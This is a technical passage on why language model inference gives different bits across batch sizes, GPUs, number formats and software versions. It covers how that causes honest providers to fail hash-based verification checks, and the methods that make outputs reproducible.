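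**Several GPUs.** A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so it is usually split across several in one of two ways. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs and passes the results along, which doesn't alter any sums. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical outputs. Tensor parallelism splits the individual multiplications, so each GPU computes a subtotal and the GPUs then add the subtotals. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes where the sum is divided. Rhyner and colleagues note that the order in which the subtotals are added also depends on NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, which sets it based on the message size, the number of GPUs and how they are connected.

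How much these differences affect the output depends on the number format. When Rhyner and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16. MXFP4 can magnify small differences because its values are widely spaced. The two largest are 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale that 32 numbers share, so two nearly equal results on either side of 5 end up far apart. Such differences arise even though sums of 4-bit products are easier to compute exactly. In the team's training runs, FP32 could hold 99.2 per cent of the matrix results without rounding, whatever the order of addition.

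**Software versions.** A new version of a library may contain new kernels or choose differently among the old ones. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes the company's documentation. NVIDIA promises that cuBLAS will produce the same bits on every run if the software version, chip architecture and number of processors stay the same, but it makes no such promise across versions.

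Cankaya measured how upgrading CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPUs, affects results. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical results on an A100 in all 29 layers sampled. But between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B differed by 1 to 5 per cent, and the error accumulated from layer to layer. NVIDIA's release notes describe changes in the available kernels, and Cankaya attributes the difference to these changes. According to Yang and colleagues, a driver update can also change results, because the driver sometimes does the last stage of translating a program for the chip.

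### Random, or only dependent on conditions?

None of the causes described so far makes a machine random. A kernel is deterministic if it gives the same bits whenever it runs on the same inputs under the same conditions. It is invariant to a condition if changing that condition does not change the bits. A kernel can be deterministic without being invariant to batch size, software version or chip. Rhyner and colleagues similarly distinguish three properties: identical results across repeated runs, across different ways of dividing the work, and across chips from different manufacturers. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and a machine that has the first may lack the other two.

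Many accounts of the problem blur this distinction. The common explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, they finish in an unpredictable order, and the order of the additions changes with it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), for example, lists thread scheduling first among what can change the order of computation.

The same machine can produce different bits when it repeats a computation, because of an instruction called an atomic add. Suppose 100 processors each have to add a number to the same total. With atomic adds, the hardware guarantees that every number gets counted, but not in what order. The processors add their numbers in the order they finish, which depends on memory delays and on the chip's clock speed and temperature. A verifier therefore couldn't predict the resulting bits from any record of the software or the batch.

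Thinking Machines argues that this seldom happens in a language model. Its first piece of evidence is that multiplying the same two large BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives identical results every time, although the GPU is running thousands of threads in parallel. Atomic adds are mostly unnecessary because one processor can usually complete a whole sum. When several have to share a sum, the kernel can collect their subtotals and add them in a set order. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) likewise calls them uncommon in modern inference and treats the batch as the main source of variation.

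On this account, the variation comes from unpredictable traffic. If the server is busier the second time a customer sends a prompt, it processes the prompt in a batch of a different size, the library picks different kernels, and the sums come out differently. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers. The customer can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same process, in which small differences from matrix multiplication, attention and normalization accumulate across layers and tokens.

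The better evidence that batch size causes the variation comes from an experiment. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got a variety of answers. When it replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels removed only the effect of batch size, so the variation would have remained if threads finishing in random order had caused it.

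Thinking Machines also claims that varying load is the main reason nearly all providers give inconsistent answers. Its experiment doesn't establish this, since it used one open model on the company's own installation. A provider that sends some requests to A100s and others to H100s would have a second source of variation, and a customer couldn't tell which source had caused a difference.

Some conditions unrelated to arithmetic also change the output and are easy to overlook. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, some GPUs received a different date from others, and for that reason alone the answers to as many as 37.6 per cent of the questions differed between GPUs. This looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

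### What stays the same when the conditions do

Cankaya tested whether ordinary serving software is deterministic by running unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another widely used program for running models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs with no special reproducibility settings switched on. The prompts were typically about 10,000 tokens long. To compare text generation, Cankaya made both runs process the same tokens and then measured the distance between their internal states or token probabilities.

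That distance was exactly zero when the chip type, the software versions, the number format and its kernel, the split of the model across GPUs, and the batch size stayed fixed. Separate cards of the same type, rented from two companies, also agreed to the last bit, which rules out manufacturing variation as a cause. In a test of seven kinds of GPU, with ten runs on each, every GPU reproduced its own results exactly.

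The content of the other requests had no effect, which fits the explanation above, since the library chooses a kernel by the shape of the matrix and not by the numbers in it. Mixture-of-experts models might be an exception. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, so the content of the other requests affects how many tokens each sub-network receives, which could in principle change the kernel. Cankaya's bit-identical results for these models come from repeated runs, which don't settle the question.

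When the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, all batch sizes gave the same bits, apparently because the matrix was already so large that the library always used the same kernel. When it was generating text, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave matching bits, but less often as the text grew longer.

Cankaya found some true randomness in models with integer formats. A version of Qwen3 8B compressed with GPTQ gave different probabilities each time, but only when vLLM used one kernel to unpack the compressed weights. That kernel's source code contains atomic adds. With another kernel, Marlin, the same model was deterministic, and so was a version compressed with a different method, AWQ. Thinking Machines is therefore right that inference doesn't need atomic adds, but some kernels use them.

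Kimi K2 Thinking, an important INT4 model, also gave varying results in Cankaya's tests, and Cankaya traced the variation to the step that unpacks its weights. An honest host running the model on that software would fail to match its own hash, even on the same machine with the same batch.

**Different chips.** The seven kinds of GPU fell into groups. Two versions of the A100 matched each other exactly, as did two versions of the H100 and the closely related H200. The A40 and the L40S matched nothing else. Cankaya attributes the groups to tensor-core generations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the A40 belongs to the same generation as the A100 and still didn't match it. Khattak and Mikaitis also found that the A100 and the L40S have identical tensor-core arithmetic in FP16, the format used in the test, and Badash and colleagues found that the two chip families share one structure.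 More likely, the library chose different kernels for these chips, as it did in Cooper and colleagues' tests, although differences in the lookup tables for exponentials could contribute.

**Which causes are largest.** Cankaya ranks them roughly as follows. The number format has the biggest effect, then the program used for attention, then the type of chip. Batch size, the division among GPUs, and the difference between reading and writing come last. Part of the evidence is a set of replays in which a computation from one type of chip, an A100 or an H100, was repeated on the other with one setting deliberately wrong. Cankaya divided the resulting difference by the difference that the change of chip causes alone, so a ratio near 1 means that the wrong setting is invisible. For the reading stage the ratios were:

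| Setting changed | Difference relative to a change of chip alone |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights made by another method (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 |
| Attention program | 10.5 |
| Batch size | 1.08 |
| Kernel for unpacking the same 4-bit weights | 0.99 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each multiplication | 0.90 |

The difference in the first row comes from the weights rather than from rounding. AWQ and GPTQ choose different 4-bit values for the weights, so a provider that promised one and ran the other has departed from the specification. The attention program is harder to classify. All the programs tested calculate the same formula, and a provider could switch between them for speed without intending to cheat. Yet switching moves the results about ten times as far as changing from one chip generation to another.

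## How often does an honest provider fail a hash check?

If the verifier uses a different kind of chip from the provider, an honest provider almost always fails a hash check on the model's internal numbers and often fails one on the text. Rounding differences rarely change a token, but the longer the answer, the more likely it is that at least one token changes.

### How a rounding difference changes the text

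At temperature 0, a rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which logit is highest. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model running in BF16. Two runs on the same question produced the same text until the next word could be either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75 per cent to 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. The runs continued with different words, and every later token then depended on a different text.

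Cooper and colleagues measured how often such close choices come up by recording the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, at 2.6 million positions in the output of three small models. The median margin ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, and a margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But the margin was below 0.1 at about 1 per cent of positions. In BF16, moving to another type of GPU changed the margin by a median of 0.063, which is enough to reverse many of those choices.

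BF16 makes the problem worse because it stores logits coarsely. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, which was also the median margin at the points where the BF16 texts first diverged. Sometimes the top two logits round to the same number. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, in both BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. The texts differed for 59 of 100 maths prompts, and in 30 of those the top two BF16 logits were exactly tied. Software breaks a tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token with the lower number, but on another machine a tiny difference may remove the tie and put the other token ahead. The rounding errors inside the model were about as large for the prompts whose texts stayed the same, so whether the texts diverged depended on how close the top logits were rather than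 on the size of the errors.

A provider that promised BF16 and ran FP16 has departed from the specification, so these are not false rejection rates. But the same experiments show that a change in the text can matter little to the customer, and a hash check can't distinguish a harmless rewording from a wrong answer. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave the same full text in both formats only 26.2 per cent of the time, yet the programs passed or failed the same tests 97.6 per cent of the time. The change of format mattered more in maths, where the same model got 27 of 100 questions right in one format and 28 in the other, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong.

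### Hashing the numbers instead of the text

A hash of the logits fails even when no choice between tokens is close. Cooper and colleagues ran their three models on an A100, an L40S and an H100, keeping the weights in 16 bits but doing the arithmetic in FP32. The typical change in the margin from one GPU to another fell to a few hundred-thousandths, and the text almost always stayed the same. But the margin was identical to the last bit on the A100 and the L40S at only 4.0 per cent of positions, and at 2.3 per cent in comparisons with the H100. Identical logits always give identical margins, so a hash of all the logits would match at no more positions than that, and an answer of even ten tokens would almost never pass.

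Between different chips, more precise arithmetic therefore prevents most text hash mismatches but not logit hash mismatches, because it shrinks the rounding differences without removing them, and any remaining difference in the logits changes their hash. Some text hashes will still fail to match. For small margins, the share of positions below a given margin is roughly proportional to that margin, so cutting the rounding differences to a tenth cuts the flips to about a tenth, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

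The numbers match far more often on a single type of GPU. When only the batches changed, the margins were identical at 100 per cent of positions with FP32 arithmetic and at 95 to 99 per cent with ordinary BF16. But a 1,000-token answer in BF16 would still differ at 10 to 50 positions, and a single difference would change a hash of the whole answer.

### Measured failure rates for text

In the best-known measurement, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers. Starting at the 103rd, 992 answers had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City".

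Given these counts, two answers picked at random match at most 7.8 per cent of the time, the share of the most common answer. If the verifier's rerun varied as much as the original runs did, this honest server would fail at least 92 per cent of hash checks against itself. A hash of only the first 102 tokens would have passed every time. One prompt can't establish a general failure rate, but it shows that the rate can depend heavily on the length of the output being hashed.

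Cooper and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and question set, using four sets of maths and science questions. With ordinary BF16 arithmetic, the text differed between at least two of the three GPU types for 31 to 100 per cent of questions, with a median of about 85 per cent. On a single GPU type, batching the requests differently changed 6 to 25 per cent of answers in ten combinations and none in the other two. With FP32 arithmetic, changing the GPU type affected no answers in seven combinations and at most 0.51 per cent in the other five.

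Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, for a total of twelve setups. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of thought before it answers. For this model, at least two of the twelve setups gave different texts on over 90 per cent of the problems in the maths benchmark MATH500 in BF16, and on 2.2 per cent in FP32. A verifier compares only two setups, and the BF16 figure would be lower for any single pair.

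Accuracy and answer length also varied across the twelve setups. In BF16, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. FP16 reduced these figures to 5.74 points and 5,990 tokens, and FP32 reduced both to zero. An ordinary chat model of the same size had standard deviations of only 1.71 points and 211 tokens in BF16, partly because its answers were capped at 2,048 tokens instead of 32,768. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, and few providers would use it just to pass a check. The variation in accuracy also means that an honest host can score several points below the official service on a small benchmark through no fault of its own.

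*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports failures in a much smaller experiment where nothing was deliberately changed. While testing a system for proving inference, Lim and Yong set up the same model ten times on a GPU. After each setup, they ran it three times and compared the second and third runs with the first. Four of the 20 comparisons did not match token for token. They attribute the mismatches to the order of floating-point operations but did not identify the kernel responsible. With so few comparisons, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent. Two of the four mismatches also came from the same setup, where one odd first run would have caused both. Cankaya's repeated runs on ordinary serving software were nearly always identical, so this result may reflect one unusual program more than inference in general.

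Karvonen and colleagues counted matching tokens instead of matching answers. For each setup, they generated about a million tokens from 2,000 chat prompts, at temperature 1 with a known seed, and replayed the text on an H200 with vLLM. They summarize the result as over 98 per cent agreement between provider and verifier, but some of their detailed figures are lower. Agreement was about 99 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was about 99.9 per cent when the provider used the verifier's setup, 98 per cent when the provider split the model across four GPUs, 97 per cent on a single A100, and 95 per cent with Hugging Face Transformers in place of vLLM.

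### From tokens to whole responses

A text hash passes only if every token matches. If each token matches with probability *q*, independently of the others, a response of *n* tokens passes with probability:

P(pass) = qⁿ

Token agreement that sounds excellent can leave few whole responses intact:

| Agreement per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically 0 |
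| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For 99 per cent of honest 1,000-token responses to pass, no more than about one token in 100,000 could differ.

Because the independence assumption is wrong, the formula tends to overestimate the number of failures when *q* is an average over many different prompts. Close choices cluster in certain prompts and at certain points in a response. The Feynman answers, for example, agreed for 102 tokens and then split. Suppose that half of all responses never flip and the other half match on 96 per cent of tokens. The average match rate is 98 per cent, which the formula converts to a 13 per cent pass rate for 100-token responses, but about 51 per cent would actually pass.

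Cooper and colleagues tested a version of the formula. They estimated each token's chance of flipping from the margins and the differences between GPUs, then predicted how many answers would change. In the 18 cases where some answers changed, the prediction was typically 1.5 times the measured rate. That is close enough for a rough estimate, given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08 to 100 per cent.

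### What one failed check says

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 responses, of which 1 per cent are false. The hash check rejects all 100 false responses and also 20 per cent of the honest ones, which is within the range that Cooper and colleagues found for changing batches on one type of GPU. It then rejects 1,980 honest responses, so only 100 of its 2,080 rejections, or 4.8 per cent, are cheats. The share depends heavily on the false rejection rate:

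| Honest responses that fail | Honest responses rejected | Share of rejections that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8,415 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |

When honest responses fail 85 per cent of the time, the median for different GPU types, a failed check is almost no evidence that a response is false. A verifier who thought 1 per cent of responses were false should raise that estimate to only 1.2 per cent for a response that fails. An inspector who investigated every failure would clear the provider about 99 times out of 100.

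### Checking the same provider many times

Repeated checks help against a provider that cheats on every response. Out of 20 checks, it would fail about 20, while an honest provider with a 20 per cent failure rate would fail about 4. Occasional cheating is much harder to detect. As calculated earlier, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that falsifies 1 per cent of its responses, but they are just as likely to reject an honest one if each check wrongly fails 1 per cent of the time.

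The verifier could allow a few failures before it acts. An honest provider would average three failures in 300 checks, and the cheating provider about six. If the verifier acts only on eight or more, it wrongly accuses about 1 per cent of honest providers but catches only about a quarter of cheating ones. To catch 95 per cent of cheating providers while still wrongly accusing only about 1 per cent of honest ones, it needs roughly 2,300 checks. If honest responses fail 20 per cent of the time, it needs about 40,000 checks.

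Even 40,000 checks would be enough only if the verifier knew the honest failure rate almost exactly, because falsifying 1 per cent of responses raises the failure rate only from 20 to 20.8 per cent. In honest runs on a single type of GPU, the rate varied far more than that across combinations of model and question set. A change in customers' questions could easily hide the cheating or be mistaken for it.

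A verifier that acts on a single failure needs a very low rate of false failures. For an honest provider to have a 95 per cent chance of passing all 300 checks, no more than about one check in 5,800 can wrongly fail. With 1,000-token answers, that allows about one flipped token in 5.8 million. Even the FP32 runs, where up to 0.51 per cent of answers differed between GPUs, don't reliably meet that standard.

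### Fines, deposits and votes

False rejections also weaken the penalties that are supposed to deter cheating. Lim and Yong give a simple condition for a fine to work. If *a* is the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects a false response, *F* the fine and *g* the gain from cheating, then a provider that cares only about its average profit stays honest when adF > g. The condition assumes that honest providers never pay. If they fail an audit with probability *f*, they pay afF on average, and only the difference between the two failure rates deters anyone:

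a(d − f)F > g

An honest provider's average loss per job is therefore more than f/(d − f) times the gain from cheating. If the check catches every false response but also rejects 20 per cent of honest ones, the loss is more than a quarter of the gain. If it rejects 85 per cent of honest ones, the loss is more than five times the gain. A larger fine deters more cheating but raises the honest provider's loss in proportion. If honest and false responses fail equally often, no fine can deter cheating.

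False rejections do more harm when the check is weak, because a weak check needs large fines to deter cheating. In the largest test in *Seal, Then Sample*, an audit had a 3 in 161 chance of covering a single false step. Lim and Yong calculate that if one job in ten is audited, the fine must be more than 537 times the gain from cheating. If a failed hash check triggered a fine of that size, falsely rejecting 1 per cent of audited jobs would cost an honest provider, on average, about half of what a cheat stands to gain.

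A system that takes the whole deposit after one mismatch is harsher still. With a 1 per cent false rejection rate, an honest provider would lose its deposit after 100 checks on average. EigenAI avoids most of this risk by requiring reruns on the same type of GPU with the same software.

Majority votes can penalize honest providers for using a less common chip. In a hypothetical network, 70 per cent of providers use A100s and 30 per cent use H100s. All are honest, but their internal numbers match only those from the same type of chip. If an H100 owner votes with two providers picked at random, both will have A100s 49 per cent of the time, and the H100 owner will lose. An A100 owner will lose only 9 per cent of the time. The H100 owner could avoid most of the penalties by switching to A100s, even though this wouldn't make its work more honest.

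When servers vote on the correct text, there may be no majority. If three servers behaved like the one in the Feynman experiment, at least two would produce the same text at most about 23 per cent of the time. In Proof of Sampling, any mismatch between the first two servers triggers a vote of the whole network, so a procedure meant for rare disputes would run after most long answers.

### The excuse this gives a cheat

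A provider that fails a check can blame its hardware, and a verifier often can't disprove this from the number of matching tokens. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on about 97 per cent of tokens both when an honest provider ran it on an A100 and when a provider secretly reduced the weights to FP8 on an H200. An honest run with Hugging Face Transformers matched on only 95 per cent, and a model with weights reduced to 4 bits matched on 93 per cent. A verifier strict enough to reject the FP8 model on this measure would also have rejected the two honest setups.

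Real services can also diverge from a reference for other innocent reasons. The same researchers tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025 and found that three diverged from the BF16 reference by more than FP8 alone would explain. Two of the three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably accounted for much of the difference. Using the older template violates the specification if the specification names a newer one, but it doesn't suggest that either host was trying to save money.

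If a provider blames a failed hash check on its hardware, the verifier can test that claim by rerunning the request on the chip, software and batch size the provider says it used. This works only if the provider recorded those details before the check. Otherwise, the provider can wait for a failure and then name whichever setup is hardest for the verifier to reproduce.

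## Can all honest machines be made to produce the same bits?

Honest machines get the same bits if they add the same numbers in the same order and round at the same points. Providers can arrange this on a single type of machine, and one company reports that doing so reduces its speed by less than 5 per cent. Different types of chip can also be made to produce the same bits, but much more slowly.

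### Comparing only matched machines

Volunteer computing projects faced this problem long before language model providers did. BOINC, a program that sends pieces of scientific calculations to people's home computers, can give each job to two unrelated computers and compare the results. *BOINC* (2019) describes an option called homogeneous redundancy, for calculations whose rounding varies between machines. The program sorts computers into classes whose members compute identical results. Once it has sent a job to one computer, it sends further copies only to others in the same class. According to BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, sorting by operating system and processor manufacturer gives about 15 classes, and adding the processor model gives about 80. Projects can then require results to match exactly.

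In *Validation problems (update)*, valterc (2014), an administrator of one such project, reported that correct results from Windows computers were failing validation against correct results from other machines. The project put the two groups in separate classes and kept its bit-for-bit comparison. *SETI@home* (2025) reports that the project of that name, which searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life, instead accepted two results if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz and their power within 1 per cent. This required choosing a tolerance for each quantity, which is unnecessary with matched classes.

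The same approach works for language models, and EigenAI uses it, but the classes have to be narrower. To get identical bits, Cankaya had to match everything from the type of GPU to the batch size. Two providers can agree on most of this in advance without slowing anything down, but not on the batch size, which depends on how many customers are waiting. A provider could process every request alone, but it would lose most of its throughput. A few kernels use atomic adds and can produce different bits from one run to the next, so the specification has to exclude them.

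Narrow classes make voting less safe. Suppose one chip makes up 10 per cent of a network. Someone who owns 7 per cent of the network, all of it on that chip, controls 70 per cent of the class and can win any two-thirds vote in it. A verifier that reruns the work itself avoids this problem, but it needs a machine from every class it checks.

### Removing the effect of the batch

*God Does Not Play Dice* defines a kernel as batch-invariant if any request's outputs are identical to the last bit in any two batches that contain it, regardless of the batch sizes, the other requests, or the request's position. The definition assumes that both batches run on the same hardware and software.

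In a model on one GPU, only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention involve long sums, so Thinking Machines had to fix the order of addition only in these three. Normalization is the easiest. The kernel gives each token's numbers to one processor, which adds them in the same order however many tokens there are. When there are fewer tokens than processors, some processors are idle.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiled one kernel, with a fixed tile size and tensor-core instruction, and used it for every shape of matrix. The kernel never splits a sum between processors. Using one kernel for every shape wastes the most work in small batches. If the instruction handles 256 rows at a time and the batch has only 32, seven eighths of the arithmetic is useless.

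Attention has to split long conversations among processors. Ordinary kernels set the number of sections, so they may split 1,000 tokens into four sections of 250 or five of 200. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the sections instead. If each holds 256 tokens, 1,000 tokens always make three full sections and one of 232, and any number of processors can share them. Its software also puts new tokens into the KV cache before attention starts, so the boundaries don't depend on which tokens were already cached.

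This last step lets a verifier check hashes by replaying the text. When a model generates its thousandth token, the previous 999 are already in the cache, but a verifier replaying the finished text starts with an empty cache. If the boundaries are the same in both cases, a hash recorded during generation can match one from the replay.

The best evidence that a verifier can reproduce the generator's bits by processing a finished answer in one pass comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on them. The training software also processes each finished answer in one pass. Thinking Machines got bitwise identical results from generation and training when it used its kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports the same for Qwen3 1.7B, even though vLLM generated the text and a separate program, TorchTitan, did the training.

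Fixed-order kernels don't guarantee the same bits if the software still chooses between them according to the batch. *Detent* (2026) lists several places where this happens. FlashAttention-3, a common attention kernel, sets its number of sections and tile width based on the batch. Mixture-of-experts software looks up its settings in a table by token count. When several GPUs combine their subtotals, the method depends on how many bytes the batch sends. *Detent* removes the batch's influence on these choices and lets the user supply the kernels.

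*CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so that the library always picks the same kernel. It can then keep most ordinary kernels, provided that a request's position in the batch doesn't affect its result. It also describes multi-GPU kernels that add all subtotals in the same tree, however many GPUs share the work.

None of these methods makes an A100 agree with an H100, because the two chips' tensor cores round differently.

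### What batch invariance costs

Published figures for the slowdown range from "minimal" to more than 100 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. Thinking Machines measured the often-quoted 20 per cent for matrix multiplication alone, compared with NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Cankaya cites it as a loss of throughput, but the loss for a whole server was larger. Running Qwen3-8B on one GPU, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each, while the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and one with a better attention kernel took 42.

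SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, built its deterministic mode on the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives its overhead as 34.35 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines. The second number is the increase from 26 to 42 seconds, so both appear to be increases in running time. *LLM-42* reports a fall in throughput instead, of 24 to 36 per cent across eight workloads on SGLang. These two results agree better than they seem to, since 34 per cent more time means 26 per cent less throughput. Converted to running time, the figures are:

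| Comparison | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication alone, against cuBLAS | about 25% |
| vLLM server, first version | 112% |
| vLLM server, better attention kernel | 62% |
| SGLang server, its developers' figure | 34% |
| SGLang server, outside test with eight workloads | 32–56% |

Much of this slowdown comes from unoptimized code rather than the fixed order. In *LLM-42*'s tests on an H100 with matrices from Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant multiplication kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reached 527 trillion. *LLM-42* attributes the gap partly to the lack of split-K, which batch invariance rules out, and partly to newer H100 features that the kernel didn't use.

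Companies that have written their own kernels report much less overhead. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, from May 2026, puts the overhead at under 5 per cent for a complete system that holds live spoken conversations. The system's attention kernel uses sections of 4,096 tokens for both reading and writing. For a while the batch-invariant version was the faster one, because the company had also written faster code for communication between GPUs.

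*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes the overhead of its kernels as "minimal" without giving a percentage. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and dropped split-K in most cases. It reports that its optimized matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major scenarios. For attention during generation, it uses two kernels. The first processes each conversation on one of the chip's processors, which is efficient when there are enough conversations to fill the chip. The last few conversations would leave most of the chip idle, so the second kernel divides each of them among several processors, while adding the numbers in the same order as the first kernel.

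Both companies are describing their own systems, whose kernels are tuned to their own models and chips. A small host that runs dozens of models on rented GPUs would have to use general-purpose kernels, so SGLang's 34 per cent is probably a better guide to the slowdown it would see. But SGLang's figure is from September 2025, and *Detent*, from November 2026, claims near-normal speed for its own approach.

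### Generating fast and checking afterwards

*LLM-42* keeps the ordinary kernels and corrects their output afterwards. It works as follows:

1. The model generates a short window of tokens, such as 32 or 64, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. The software runs the model over that window again in one pass. It always processes the same number of tokens, with padding if necessary, so the kernels always add in the same order.
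3. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the software releases them to the customer. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the second pass's choice at that point and discards the rest. Generation resumes from there.
4. The software also replaces the window's entries in the KV cache with those from the second pass, because the internal numbers can differ slightly even when the tokens match.

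This adds little computation because rounding seldom changes a token, and over half of the requests needed no correction. Longer windows led to more regeneration, with Llama 3.1 8B regenerating 6.8 per cent of its tokens when windows were 32 tokens long and 46.4 per cent when they were 256. Short windows use the GPU inefficiently in the second pass, so the software checks windows from several requests together. When every request had to be reproducible, regeneration ranged from 0 to 11 per cent across the eight workloads. LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of them and 6 per cent slower on the other.

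LLM-42's advantage over SGLang is greatest when few requests need reproducible output. In a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed it, SGLang had to run the whole batch with slow kernels. Its throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415, while LLM-42 reached 911.

The paper's method is meant to make results reproducible for the provider's own users, but a verifier could use it too. The second pass already replays finished tokens, so a verifier with the same type of GPU, software and pass size could repeat it. Any hash of internal numbers would have to come from that pass, because the numbers from the first pass still depend on the batch.

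### One order on every chip

Machines with different chips can produce the same bits only if software controls every addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a library called RepOps that does this. The company Gensyn built it for a system in which several providers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. This system requires honest providers to get identical results.

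RepOps divides the work only where the order doesn't matter. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can compute thousands of entries of the result at once, because they don't affect each other. Within each entry, the GPU adds the products one at a time from first to last. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, so it doesn't depend on each chip's approximations.

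Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, both in FP32. With RepOps, a 1-billion-weight Llama model took 58 per cent longer on an A100 and 218 per cent longer on the smaller, older T4. An 8-billion-weight Llama took 98 per cent longer on an A100 with more memory. These figures understate the slowdown a provider would typically see, because few providers use FP32. If FP32 roughly doubles the running time, as it did for Yuan and colleagues, the larger model would take about four times as long with RepOps as it normally does in BF16.

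Cankaya notes that software can't change the order of additions inside a tensor core. Requiring all machines to add floating-point numbers in the same order therefore rules out tensor cores, the fastest circuits on the GPU.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended RepOps to ordinary processors and Apple's GPUs. Besides the order of addition, they had to settle several other differences:

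- RepOps never uses the combined multiply-and-add instruction, so it rounds twice on every chip.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while the other chips keep them. RepOps makes every chip treat them as zero.
- The same seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

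The general rule is for every machine to match the least capable one, even when its hardware could do better. The third difference also matters to a verifier that checks sampling, because a seed fixes the random choices only if the specification also names the generator.

Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s, so that anyone can repeat any single training step on a home computer and get the same bits. They compared its speed with that of ordinary PyTorch in BF16, a better baseline than the earlier test used. On a server with eight GPUs, RepOps was 12.2 times slower in BF16 and 6.8 times slower with a version of the model that does most of its multiplication in INT8. With six servers, the INT8 version was 5.2 times slower, partly because a slow network delayed PyTorch more. Adding up results from different servers in a fixed order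 was 13 per cent slower than the usual method with two servers and took 3.5 times as long with six.

These are training speeds, and the ratio for inference could differ. Still, a provider competing on price is unlikely to accept anything close to a fivefold slowdown.

### Integers instead of fractions

INT8 was faster than BF16 in RepOps because it could use tensor cores. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the total is the same in any order and on any chip if it fits in the available bits. The product of two 8-bit integers between −127 and 127 is at most 16,129, so a 32-bit total can hold more than 130,000 such products, and few sums in a language model are that long.

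Most models sold as INT4 or INT8 don't get this benefit. The host stores their weights as integers, but its software may convert them to floating point before multiplying and adding. The GPTQ model that gave Cankaya different results on every run was one of these.

In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) converts the entire forward pass to integers, as designers of cryptographic proofs also do. The software, tritify, stores each number as an integer multiplied by a scale shared by a whole block of numbers. The scale consists of an integer and a binary shift, so applying it requires only an integer multiplication and a fixed rounding rule. The software looks up exponentials in a precomputed table and calculates square roots with an integer algorithm.

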